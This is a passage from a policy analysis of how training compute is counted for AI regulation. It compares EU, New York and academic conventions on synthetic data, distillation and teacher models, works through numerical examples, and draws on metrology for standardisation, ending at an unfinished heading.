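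An experiment by Silver and colleagues casts doubt on that last argument, because it shows that self-play data can be stored and used to train other networks. To compare network designs, they trained four networks on a fixed set of games that AlphaGo Zero had generated after 72 hours of training. One network had the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, and another had the design of an earlier program, AlphaGo Lee. Changing to a newer type of network improved playing strength by more than 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. Merging two separate networks into one added about another 600.

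So data can depend on a model's current state when the developer generates it and still be reusable afterwards. This doesn't affect AlphaGo Zero's own count, because the search was part of its training, but it does affect the counts for the four later networks. Erben and colleagues would presumably treat the stored games as a reusable dataset and exclude the search, while the Commission would include it as long as the games remained private.

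The distinction also gives developers a way to reduce their count. A developer could pause training, have the model generate a trillion tokens, store them, and train a new model on them. Erben and colleagues would count the generation if the developer did the same work inside one continuous run. Reinforcement learning for language models also happens in rounds, and the developer can store the rollouts, so a long round could be hard to distinguish from a separate dataset. The Commission's rule avoids this problem because it counts private data whether the developer generates it during the run or beforehand.

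### How much compute developers spend on it

GPT-4o, a larger model, generated much of the training data for Microsoft's phi-4. Epoch AI estimated that generating this data took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pre-training, which it calls a relatively extreme case. If a developer used the same proportion in addition to pre-training, a pre-training run of just over 8 × 10^24 operations would take its model past the EU threshold.

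The estimate dates from 2025 and concerns one model, so it is a poor guide to what the largest developers spend now. The company budgets that Denain and Wu analysed don't show how much goes to synthetic data either, because they group it with experiments and other research.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute include pre-training and post-training but not synthetic data generation. Anyone who uses them to predict which models will pass the EU threshold will therefore tend to underestimate compute, most of all for the developers that rely most on generated data. According to Epoch AI, President Biden's revoked executive order did not include synthetic data generation either.

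The kind of data developers generate is also changing. For Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot used models to produce entire practice environments, including tasks, tool descriptions and grading criteria. Developers also use models to judge the quality of existing text or to add missing reasoning steps to simple mathematics problems. A count of the tokens in the final training set would leave out much of this computation. Developers would need to record it as they prepare the data, because they may not be able to reconstruct it later.

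## Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The student's developer can count the compute used to train the student in the ordinary way. The teacher's training compute is harder to account for, because it may be many times larger and the student benefits from all of it.

### Learning from probabilities or from answers

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. After "The cat sat on the", a teacher might give "mat" a probability of 60%, "floor" 25% and "sofa" 10%. In ordinary training, a student would learn only that the next token in the text was "mat". In distillation, it can learn to match all the teacher's probabilities by minimising this loss:

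Loss = −Σ p(x) × log q(x)

Here p is the teacher's probability for token x, q is the student's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Ordinary training uses the same formula, but with p set to 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. The teacher's probabilities carry more information about each token, so the student can learn more from the same text.

To supply them, the teacher has to process the text too, which takes two operations per parameter and token. If T is the number of active parameters in the teacher, N the number in the student and D the number of tokens, the compute is:

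C ≈ 6 × N × D + 2 × T × D

A teacher three times the student's size doubles the compute needed to train the student, and one ten times the size more than quadruples it. The extra compute almost disappears if the two models train together on the same text, because the teacher has to calculate its predictions for its own training anyway. Meta trained one of its Llama 4 models this way, a method Epoch AI calls codistillation.

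In the second kind of distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them as ordinary text. The developer doesn't need the teacher's probabilities, so this works with any model offered as a paid service. It is also a form of synthetic data generation, and definitions differ on where the boundary lies. Epoch AI uses "distillation" for learning from logits and "synthetic data" for learning from generated text. An early version of a New York bill, published by the New York State Senate, covered both, defining distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model "or the output of a larger" model to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

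The European Commission has separate rules for synthetic data and distillation but doesn't define distillation. It counts the forward passes that generate private synthetic data. For distillation, it excludes the compute used to train the teacher but doesn't mention the compute used to run it. Running the teacher probably counts, since the general rule includes all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. A shared convention could avoid this ambiguity by applying one rule to both synthetic data and distillation, since the teacher performs the same forward passes either way.

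### How much compute the student saves

The best-known figure comes from DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train. Most of the saving came from much shorter training, since a model with 60% of the parameters would still take about 60% of the compute if it trained on the same number of tokens. DistilBERT's developers also built it from some of BERT's layers, so it began with part of BERT's training already done.

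Pistillo and Villalobos cite a newer model, MiniMA, whose developers distilled it from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with a fiftieth of the compute. Like the DistilBERT figure, this figure compares the student with its teacher, so it doesn't show how good the same student would have been without a teacher.

A more useful comparison comes from experiments with a method called MiniLLM, in which the best distilled models performed as well as models trained without a teacher while using 60% less compute. An undistilled model would therefore need 2.5 times as much compute to match a distilled one, far less than the factor of 33 implied by DistilBERT.

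If that saving leaves out the teacher's forward passes, distillation may not reduce total computation. For each token the student trains on, the student's training takes 6 × N operations and the undistilled alternative would take 15 × N. The teacher adds 2 × T, so distillation lowers the total only if the teacher is less than 4.5 times the student's size. With a larger teacher, the developer moves computation from the student to the teacher, which could still make sense because the smaller model takes less computation to run afterwards.

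Pistillo and Villalobos use a compute saving of up to about tenfold in their policy proposals. They assume that a student can be ten times smaller than its teacher, and treat the difference in size as an equal difference in compute. This is a rough upper estimate, because compute also depends on how many tokens the student trains on. The measurements also come from models far smaller than today's largest, so no single conversion factor seems reliable enough for a convention.

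### Four ways to count the teacher

Suppose a teacher with 1 trillion active parameters was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A student with 100 billion parameters is trained on the teacher's probabilities for 10 trillion tokens. The student's own training takes 6 × 10^24 operations, and the teacher's forward passes take 2 × 10^25. The developer stores the probabilities and uses them to train nine more students of the same size.

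Training the teacher takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, running it once over the text takes 2 × 10^25, and training the ten students takes 6 × 10^25, for a total of 2 × 10^26. The table shows the totals that would be reported for the students under four rules.

| What counts toward each student | Each student | Ten students added together |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own training | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^25 |
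| Its own training and the teacher's forward passes | 2.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| Its own training, the forward passes and the teacher's training | 1.46 × 10^26 | 1.46 × 10^27 |
| Its own training and a tenth of the teacher's compute | 2.0 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^26 |

If the teacher's compute doesn't count, every student is below both the EU threshold of 10^25 and the American threshold of 10^26, and the students' combined total is less than a third of the compute the developer used. This gap matters most if the developer trains a teacher above a threshold, keeps it private and sells a student below it. Pistillo and Villalobos call this an "incognito" model.

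Counting the teacher in full puts every student above both thresholds, but the combined total is more than seven times the number of operations performed. This method also exaggerates what small students can do. A student with 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, would have a count above 10^26 despite being far weaker than its teacher. If developers then used the students as teachers, each generation's count would include the whole count of the previous one.

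Dividing the teacher's compute equally among the students makes the combined total correct, but each student's count falls as the developer trains more of them. With 40 students instead of ten, each student's total would be 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. Dividing the compute used to generate a shared synthetic dataset has the same drawback.

Counting the teacher's forward passes seems the best of the four options for an individual student model. The developer runs the teacher to train the student, much as it would to produce private synthetic data. A government adding up a company's compute would again have to count the compute used to produce the stored probabilities only once.

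That still leaves out the teacher's training. Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways for the law to account for it without adding it to the student's total. The first is to regulate any student whose teacher is above the threshold. The second is to lower the threshold for distilled models in proportion to the compute they save. With a tenfold saving, the EU threshold would fall to 10^24 operations and the American one to 10^25. The student in the example would then be above the EU threshold but still below the American one.

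The first proposal is simpler to apply but would cover many small projects. Pistillo and Villalobos mention that a team of six developed Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from OpenAI's models. The second proposal depends on an uncertain estimate of the saving. With the 2.5-fold saving from the MiniLLM experiments, the EU threshold would be 4 × 10^24 instead of 10^24.

### The European and academic positions

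The Commission's final guidelines exclude the compute used to train "parent" models in distillation, "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". The quoted clause seems to cover a model that learns from an earlier version of itself. Read literally, the exclusion could let a developer leave out the model's own original training, which the Commission elsewhere requires developers to include. The sensible reading is that the developer counts that training once and doesn't count it again when the model also serves as the parent.

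The exclusion is also hard to apply when a student starts with some of its teacher's parameters, as DistilBERT did. The teacher's training would then count under the Commission's rule on reused parameters but not under its rule on distillation. The rule on reused parameters seems to fit better, since the student directly reuses part of the teacher.

The Commission's broad view of what counts as one model complicates matters further. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and it treats anything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. If a developer briefly distils its own large model into a smaller one, the two might therefore be versions of one model and share a classification. A student model with its own large pre-training run would more clearly be separate. The guidelines contain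 no test for distinguishing the two cases.

This may explain why at least one group of lawyers read the guidelines differently. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) advises that the original model's compute counts when deciding whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model. That conflicts with the exclusion if the student is a separate model, but makes sense if the student is a version of its teacher.

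Casper and colleagues want developers to count the teacher's training, and call its omission the "distillation loophole". They cite the European Commission's draft from spring 2025, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, but it does not mention distillation. The draft includes activities "directly feeding into the training of the model", which could cover training a teacher. But it excludes activities carried out before the large pre-training run, and developers normally train the teacher before the student's run begins. The draft therefore gives their reading limited support, and the final guidelines reject it.

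Their own rule depends on where the teacher comes from. If the developer in the example trained its own teacher and kept it private, the student's total would be 1.46 × 10^26. If it downloaded the same teacher for free, the total would be 2.6 × 10^25, because they exempt other developers' open models and would count only the compute for running the teacher and training the student.

Counting a teacher model's compute only when the student's developer also trained the teacher makes sense for measuring a company's effort, but less for measuring what a model can do. Two identical student models could have totals more than five times apart only because one developer trained its own teacher and the other used someone else's.

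EU law may already cover a teacher model that its developer keeps private. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if its developer uses it internally for processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". A private teacher that a company needs in order to produce a commercial student arguably meets this test. If so, the teacher would have its own compute count and legal duties, and the student's count would not need to include the teacher's training. The guidelines don't address this case, but the Commission could settle it by adding a sentence.

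### DeepSeek-V3

Casper and colleagues use the language model DeepSeek-V3 as their main example. The widely quoted cost of training it, under $6 million, excluded earlier research and experiments. Casper and colleagues say it also excluded the cost of training R1, DeepSeek's more powerful reasoning model, which served as V3's teacher.

The relationship between the two models is less simple than that account suggests, because DeepSeek trained the released version of R1 from V3's own base model. If the version that taught V3 came from the same base, much of the teacher's compute was already in V3's total. If reinforcement learning added a fifth to the base model's compute, as Epoch AI estimated for R1-Zero, the possible totals for V3 are:

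| Method | Total, relative to V3's pre-training |
|---|---|
| Leave out the teacher's training | 1.0 |
| Count each operation once | 1.2 |
| Add the teacher's full total to V3's | 2.2 |

The last method counts V3's pre-training twice. A convention that includes teachers therefore needs to count training that two models share only once, as a convention for merged models must.

On these assumptions, leaving out the teacher was a fairly small omission. Leaving out earlier research was probably a larger one, because the companies Denain and Wu studied spent little of their research computing budgets on final training runs. The cost of a single training run is still useful for comparison with other runs, but it misleads readers who take it as the cost of developing the model from scratch.

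### New York's distillation clause

New York tried to regulate distilled models without counting their teachers' compute. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, covered two kinds of "frontier model", according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second was a model distilled from one of these, if the compute for the distilled model itself cost more than $5 million.

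The cost test would have left out most small projects. If renting an H100 chip costs $2 an hour, $5 million pays for 2.5 million hours. At 40% of the chip's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, that is about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, or roughly a thirtieth of the main threshold. The student in the earlier example would have cost about $8 million to train and would have been covered. The clause would also have covered students of private teacher models, because it did not require the teacher to be on the market.

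The bill had some gaps, however. The second category included only models distilled from the first, so a student of a student was exempt. The early version of the bill also defined distillation as training a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities", so a developer could have argued that its student fell outside the definition because it was the same size as the teacher or not quite as capable.

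The distillation clause in New York's RAISE Act never took effect. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 and an amendment replacing most of its text in March 2026, according to the law firm briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the distillation clause and the cost threshold. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

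The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) redefines a frontier model as a foundation model, meaning a broadly trained and adaptable one, that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". Under this wording, the total for a separately trained student does not seem to include its teacher's training compute. If the student starts with the teacher's parameters, however, a regulator could argue that it is a modification of the teacher and that its total includes the teacher's compute.

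The amended Act still covers a private teacher above the threshold. A large developer must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments it makes of catastrophic risks from its internal use of its frontier models. But these duties apply to the teacher, and the student can be released without the safety information that the developer would have to publish for a frontier model. The original clause was better suited to distillation because it depended on whether a large model had taught the student, which is easier to determine than how much of the teacher's compute the student inherited.

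### Learning from a rival's model

All these rules assume that the student's developer knows which model was the teacher and is willing to name it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese developers of training on their models' answers without permission. A developer that does this usually cannot look up how much compute was used to train the teacher, because the teacher's owner keeps the figure secret.

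It could estimate the compute used to generate the answers, but this may be very small. If a company collects 20 billion tokens of answers from the trillion-parameter teacher in the earlier example, generating them takes 4 × 10^22 operations, less than 1% of the compute used to train the student. Training the teacher took 3,000 times as much compute as generating the answers. Counting the teacher's forward passes therefore captures a large part of the compute when a student learns from the teacher's probabilities throughout pre-training, but almost none of it when the student learns from a relatively small set of well-chosen answers.

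Casper and colleagues suggest that developers who query another company's closed model estimate the compute from what they know about the model and from market prices. This works for a customer who has invoices and has followed the owner's terms. A developer that collected the model's answers in breach of those terms would be documenting the breach in its own compute report, so it would have good reason to describe the answers as human-written or as text from the public web. The second description could be partly true, because users post chatbot answers online and developers collect them with other web text.

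The teacher's owner has better information, since it knows how much compute its model took and can count the tokens it sent to suspicious accounts. But it may not know which accounts belonged to the rival or whether the answers were used to train a particular model, and it has a commercial interest in a high estimate. If the two companies are in different countries, each government could receive a different figure and have no way to check the other's.

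A rule that counts the teacher's full training would be least reliable where it mattered most, because developers that copied a rival's model would report small totals while honest developers reported large ones. The student's own training is a better basis for comparing states, because an inspector can at least check it against the developer's chips. Developers could declare their teacher models separately, along with the teachers' training compute if they know it, so that a missing or false declaration would not change the main figure.

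## The written conventions side by side

Laws that use training compute set a threshold and explain in at most two sentences what to count. The detailed rules come from guidance, expert advice and academic proposals, which courts don't have to follow. The table includes two American measures that no longer apply, President Biden's executive order on AI and a 2025 rule on exporting AI models.

| Document | Written by | Legal force | Threshold (operations) |
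|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Parliament and Council | Binding | 10^25 |
| Guidelines on general-purpose models (2025) | European Commission | Not binding, but the basis for enforcement | The Act's 10^25 |
| SB 53 | California legislature | Binding | 10^26 |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | New York legislature | Binding from 1 January 2027 | 10^26 |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | President Biden | Revoked | 10^26 |
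| Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (2025) | US Bureau of Industry and Security | Rescinded | 10^26 |
| Study for the Joint Research Centre (2025) | Erben and colleagues | Advice | Recommends 10^26 |
| Issue brief (2024) | Frontier Model Forum | Industry recommendation | None |
| Seven accounting principles (2025) | Casper and colleagues | Academic proposal | None |

### Thresholds in law

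The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, amends the AI Act but not the article that sets the 10^25 threshold. It postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and leaves the duties for general-purpose models in place.

The European Commission can change that threshold, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object. Either can extend the period by another three months, and an objection from either stops the change.

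The counting rules are easier to change. The Commission can amend or withdraw its guidelines without waiting for Parliament or the Council, and it warns that its list of exclusions may change as technology develops. Excluding synthetic data generation from the count could remove as many models from the law's reach as modestly raising the threshold. But the Act's preamble includes synthetic data generation in training compute, so the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means, might reject that change.

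Following the guidelines doesn't give a developer formal legal protection. The Act presumes that developers comply if they meet a "harmonised standard", a technical standard that Europe's standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to European Parliament staff, the Commission instead points developers of general-purpose models to a code of practice, which doesn't carry that presumption. Harmonised standards also take a long time to produce. The Commission first asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, and only one had appeared by October 2026.

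Developers of models released in the EU before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

New York's 2026 amendment brought its RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53, and both laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations. New York's definition covers the original training run and later modifications but has no explicit rule on precision, recomputation, synthetic data or discarded versions.

The export rule would have used the count for a different purpose. Kumar and Manning (2025) explain in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that the Biden administration issued the framework near the end of its term to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI. It called models trained with more than 10^26 operations "controlled models" and restricted the export of their parameters. A developer could have sent a model just below the threshold abroad more freely, so the counting rules would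 have affected where companies could run their models as well as what they had to report. Casper and colleagues cite the framework as an example of a compute threshold but note that the government has since rescinded it.

Compute thresholds also appear outside Europe and the United States. South Korea's AI Basic Act uses training compute, with the details in a decree. Heim and Koessler found training compute among the criteria in an early draft of a Chinese AI law, but the draft has no legal force.

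### The principles behind the counts

The European Commission counts any compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions, while Erben and colleagues count only compute tied to the training process. Data preparation can therefore count under the Commission's principle, even if it happens long before training, but Erben and colleagues usually leave it out.

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre assembled 15 outside experts, who also advised the Commission on its guidelines. The Joint Research Centre (2025) released their six studies, including the one by Erben and colleagues, in October 2025, three months after the guidelines. Because the Commission had heard from the experts before it published the guidelines, it probably chose deliberately to differ on synthetic data.

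The Frontier Model Forum has no single test for what to count, but it mostly leaves out computation that doesn't add information or capability to the finished model. It regards compute as a stopgap until better ways of measuring capabilities are ready.

Casper and colleagues start from the developer's whole project. Their seven principles are:

1. Count all the money and compute that the developer spends on the way to the final system.
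2. Leave out the cost and compute behind open resources that the developer obtained for free.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require an itemised report that auditors can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which is enough to trigger the rules.
7. Update thresholds and standards regularly, for example every three or six months.

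The sixth principle addresses a weakness of any rule based on compute alone. Human-written data is expensive but uses no compute, while generated data is cheap but takes many operations. A developer could therefore stay below a compute threshold by paying for more human-written data. If the rule also had an independent cost threshold, that spending would bring the developer closer to it.

The cost test in New York's original bill had the opposite effect, because a developer could avoid the bill's main category by staying below either threshold.

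Casper and colleagues propose a cost test, but their definition of development excludes human labour, so it is unclear whether the wages of employees who write training data would count. If the developer bought the same data from a supplier, the purchase would count.

None of these proposals comes from a neutral party. Casper and colleagues describe the Frontier Model Forum as representing industry interests, and its members would benefit from lower counts. One of Casper's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation and funds the other two authors. Casper and colleagues wrote their principles without a particular law in mind, and they acknowledge that turning them into a concrete standard would take more work and perhaps political compromise.

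### Rulings item by item

The table compares the four documents that go into detail. "No rule" means that the document doesn't address the item directly.

| Item | European Commission (cumulative total) | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | All operations equal | All operations equal, but a lower factor for 1-bit models | All operations equal | No rule |
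| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Seems to count | Counts, unless it only reduces risks |
| Rollouts in reinforcement learning | Count, though not named | Count if used in training | No rule | Count |
| Training a reward model | Excluded | Excluded, unless it trains together with the main model | No rule | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including rejected samples | Excluded if reusable | No rule | Counts |
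| Generating public synthetic data | Excluded | Excluded if reusable | No rule | Excluded if obtained for free |
| Running a teacher model | Probably counts | Counts | No rule | Counts |
| Training a teacher model | Excluded | Excluded if the teacher is frozen | Seems excluded | Counts if the developer trained it and kept it private |
| Recomputation | Developers "need not" include it | Left out by the formulas | Excluded | Counts |
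| Discarded versions | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Count |
| Merging separately trained models | Training of all merged parameters counts | Shared base once, plus each version's own training | Adds them up if further joint training follows | All training counts |
| Safety testing | Excluded if purely diagnostic | Seems excluded | No rule | Excluded if it only reduces risks |
| Estimation method | Developer's choice | Both methods, averaged | Either, formula often preferable | Reasonable estimates |
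| Tolerance | 30% of the reported estimate | Activities below 20% of the total need no detailed tracking | Approximations below 5% | Regulators could set it |

On recomputation, Erben and colleagues' position follows from their two formulas, which include only the operations the model needs.

The documents agree most closely on precision and pre-training. Casper and colleagues treat recomputation, discarded versions and teacher training differently from the other three documents, which would usually produce the same total as one another on these items. The Commission and the experts who advised it disagree most about synthetic data.

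### One model, several totals

A hypothetical example shows how far the rules diverge. A developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. To produce some of this data, the developer first generates 2.5 trillion tokens with its own private 400-billion-parameter model and keeps a tenth of them. After pre-training, the new model generates 2 trillion tokens of answers for reinforcement learning, and the developer trains it on all of them. Automated tests score the answers using negligible compute.

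The developer also repeats every forward pass in pre-training to save memory and trains some versions it later discards. The table shows which activities count under the most natural reading of each document.

| Activity | Operations | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.2 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
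| Generating synthetic data | 2.0 × 10^24 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recomputation | 2.4 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes |
| Discarded versions | 3.0 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes |
| Training the 400-billion-parameter model | 3.6 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| **Total** | | **8.8 × 10^24** | **1.08 × 10^25** | **5.22 × 10^25** |

The EU threshold of 10^25 lies between the first two totals, so the developer would have to notify the Commission under the Commission's rules, but not if the EU had adopted those of Erben and colleagues. These totals differ only in the compute used to generate the synthetic data, nine tenths of which the developer discarded.

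The rules also affect when the model crosses the threshold. Under the Commission's rules, generating the data and pre-training use 9.2 × 10^24 operations. Reinforcement learning takes another 8 × 10^23 for every trillion tokens of answers, so the total reaches the 10^25 threshold after one trillion tokens, halfway through that stage. Under Erben and colleagues' rules, the finished model is still 1.2 × 10^24 operations below the threshold. The developer could release it and later add reinforcement learning on another 1.5 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold.

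The Commission's 30% error margin is wider than the gap between the two totals, and the threshold is within that margin of both. If a developer reports 8.8 × 10^24, the true figure may be from 6.2 × 10^24 to 1.14 × 10^25. If it reports 1.08 × 10^25, the range is 7.6 × 10^24 to 1.40 × 10^25.

As a result, a developer who wrongly left out synthetic data would report a number that looks acceptable under the Commission's margin. The omission would still break the guidelines, because the margin covers uncertainty in an estimate and the developer must honestly believe its figure is accurate. But a regulator who saw only the total could not tell a missing activity from a measurement error.

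Erben and colleagues' total of 8.8 × 10^24 is also uncertain, because they would take the geometric mean of it and an estimate from chip time. In their data, the two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. If the chip-time estimate for this model were higher by that factor, the mean would be 1.04 × 10^25, which would put the model above the EU threshold even without its synthetic data.

### Where the texts leave room

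Each total also depends on how the developer interprets unclear rules, or on facts that the description does not specify. The table shows a plausible low and high total for each document.

| Document | Low total | What it assumes | High total | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues | 7.2 × 10^24 | Reinforcement learning falls under the 20% exemption | 1.08 × 10^25 | Generating the data counts as running a teacher |
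| European Commission | 9.0 × 10^24 | Rejected data counts as a failed experiment | 1.32 × 10^25 | The developer chooses to include recomputation |
| Frontier Model Forum | 8.4 × 10^24 | Rollouts and synthetic data don't count | 1.08 × 10^25 | Both count |
| Casper and colleagues | 1.62 × 10^25 | The 400-billion-parameter model is another developer's free, open model | 5.22 × 10^25 | The developer trained it and kept it private |

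Erben and colleagues exclude the generation of reusable synthetic data but count the compute for running a frozen teacher. A large model that writes training text for a smaller one fits both descriptions, so it is unclear whether its compute belongs in the total. The exclusion seems to fit better, since the developer could store the text and train any other model on it. But a developer can also store and reuse a teacher's probabilities, which Erben and colleagues explicitly count.

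The 20% exemption is also unclear. Reinforcement learning makes up 18% of the 8.8 × 10^24 operations, so the developer would not have to track it in detail. Erben and colleagues add that developers must still count an exempt activity if the regulator specifically asks about it, which implies that they might not have to otherwise. On that reading, the developer could leave out reinforcement learning, even though it may have improved the model's reasoning more than any other stage.

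The Commission's rules give the low total only under a more strained reading, in which the rejected nine tenths of the data count as the product of failed experiments even though the developer needed them to select the rest.

For Casper and colleagues, the range reflects a real difference in where the 400-billion-parameter model came from.

Even the highest total is below the American threshold of 10^26, but the same disagreement would arise in the United States for a model that used ten times as much compute for every activity. Its total would be 8.8 × 10^25 without synthetic data generation and 1.08 × 10^26 with it. The lower figure seems to fit New York's definition better, because generating data beforehand is neither part of the original training run nor a modification of an earlier model. A regulator could still argue that preparing the data was part of the original run.

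An itemised report like the one Casper and colleagues propose would make most of these differences manageable. For each activity, the developer would describe its purpose, show the calculation and explain any estimate or exemption. Anyone could use the six figures for the invented model to work out its total under each document, which outsiders could not do if the developer published only one total.

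### What developers and Epoch AI publish

Published counts follow narrower conventions. Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 405B covers only pre-training, and the same approach would give 7.2 × 10^24 for the invented model. Nvidia published the number of active parameters and training tokens for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which lets readers calculate its pre-training compute.

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which puts them below the American threshold but doesn't show whether they exceed the EU's.

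Epoch AI leaves out synthetic data generation, so it would count 8.8 × 10^24 for the invented model if it knew how much reinforcement learning the developer had done. If the developer had disclosed only the parameter and training token counts, an outsider could calculate only the pre-training total.

Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's database to forecast how many models will exceed the thresholds. The database covers "notable" models, which must meet at least one of five criteria:

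- more than 1,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million;
- more than a million monthly users;
- state-of-the-art performance;
- clear historical importance.

New models can take several months to appear in it. The models it leaves out are mostly smaller ones, so their absence should matter less near the EU threshold than far below it.

Kumar and Manning reported about 30 public models above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26 as of April 2025. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 were 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26. Not all of these models would fall under EU or American rules, since some might be available only in other countries.

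These figures allow a rough estimate of how many models a change of convention could affect. In April 2025, there were about 15 times as many models above 10^25 as above 10^26. Erben and colleagues' total for the invented model differs from the Commission's by 23%. If the same pattern held just below 10^25, raising every model's count by that percentage would have put about eight more models above the EU threshold. The same calculation with the 2028 forecast gives about 11 more. Both numbers are probably too high, because few developers are likely to spend as large a share of their compute on generating data as the invented one.

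A threshold that moves with the largest models would be less sensitive to the counting convention. Erben and colleagues suggest, as one option, setting it at a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that such a threshold would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which fits Erben and colleagues' aim of identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

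If a convention raised every count by 23%, including the largest run's, the threshold would also rise by 23%, and the same models would remain above it. Only differences in how developers divide their compute between activities would still matter. But regulators would need a reliable count for the largest run, and its developer would have good reason to keep it secret.

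## What measurement bodies do, and what a compute standard would contain

Much of metrology, the science of measurement, consists of ensuring that laboratories in different countries get the same result when they measure the same object. Its institutions have been doing this for about 150 years. Their methods suit the arithmetic part of a compute count, but national greenhouse gas inventories are a better guide to which activities the count should include.

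### How laboratories in different countries agree

In 1875, 17 states signed the Metre Convention, a treaty that created the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) near Paris. The BIPM kept the metal bar and cylinder that defined the metre and the kilogram, and compared national copies with them. Physical constants now define both units, so a well-equipped laboratory can reproduce them without the originals, but laboratories still have to check whether their results agree.

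National metrology institutes, such as NIST in the United States, test one another under rules from the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM). The CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999) is a technical arrangement among the institutes' directors and creates no obligations under national or international law. Directors sign with their governments' approval and can withdraw with six months' notice.

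The main test is a key comparison:

1. Several institutes measure the same thing, often an object that travels from one laboratory to the next.
2. Each institute submits its result and an uncertainty.
3. An expert committee determines a reference value.
4. The BIPM publishes every result, its deviation from the reference value and the uncertainty of that deviation.

Suppose an institute's value for a one-kilogram weight is 20 micrograms above the reference value. If the uncertainty of the difference is 30 micrograms, the two values agree. If the difference were 80 micrograms, they would not agree, and the institute would have to look for the cause. If a significant deviation persists, the public database records it, and the institute must either withdraw the affected service or state a larger uncertainty for it.

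According to the Japanese research institute AIST's *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*, institutes from 38 member states signed the arrangement in 1999, and by January 2021 it covered institutes from 63. *Recommendations from the Working Group* (2016), by the Working Group on the CIPM MRA Review, puts the number of registered comparisons at almost 1,400.

### Whether a compute count is a measurement

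The official vocabulary of metrology comes from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology. JCGM (2012) defines measurement as obtaining, by experiment, values that can reasonably be attributed to a quantity, and notes that this can involve counting things. Three other terms help to separate the problems with compute:

- The measurand is the "quantity intended to be measured". For a steel rod, "length" is too vague, because steel expands when it warms. A one-metre rod is about 0.04 millimetres longer at 23 °C than at 20 °C, so the measurand has to be its length at a stated temperature.
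- Measurement uncertainty describes how widely the values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand are spread.
- Definitional uncertainty is the part of that spread that comes from a lack of detail in the measurand's definition. Better instruments cannot reduce it.

Counting the operations in a training run fits the definition of measurement if the developer works from records of what the computers did. An estimate made before training is a prediction, even if it turns out to be correct.

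"The training compute of this model", however, is about as vague as "the length of this rod". The invented model in the previous section had totals of 8.8 × 10^24, 1.08 × 10^25 and 5.22 × 10^25 operations under three conventions. These totals differ because each convention defines a different measurand, not because of uncertainty in measuring one quantity. Definitional uncertainty appears within a single convention. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the model's total could be anywhere from 9.0 × 10^24 to 1.32 × 10^25 operations, depending on how the developer reads the unclear rules.

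Metrologists also use quantities that are defined only by an agreed procedure. To find a metal's Rockwell hardness, a laboratory presses a hard point into it under set conditions and converts the depth of the dent into a number. A result such as "43.5 HRC" includes the name of the scale, because the number means nothing without the procedure. A compute total could likewise include the name and version of its convention.

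This would let readers know what a number means, but not which activities a convention should include. Accounting rules involve a similar choice. American rules generally require companies to record research and development as an expense immediately, while international rules require them to treat some development spending as an asset. The same company can therefore report different profits under the two systems for the same spending. Whether to count discarded versions of a model is also a choice that no experiment can settle.

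### What greenhouse gas inventories solved

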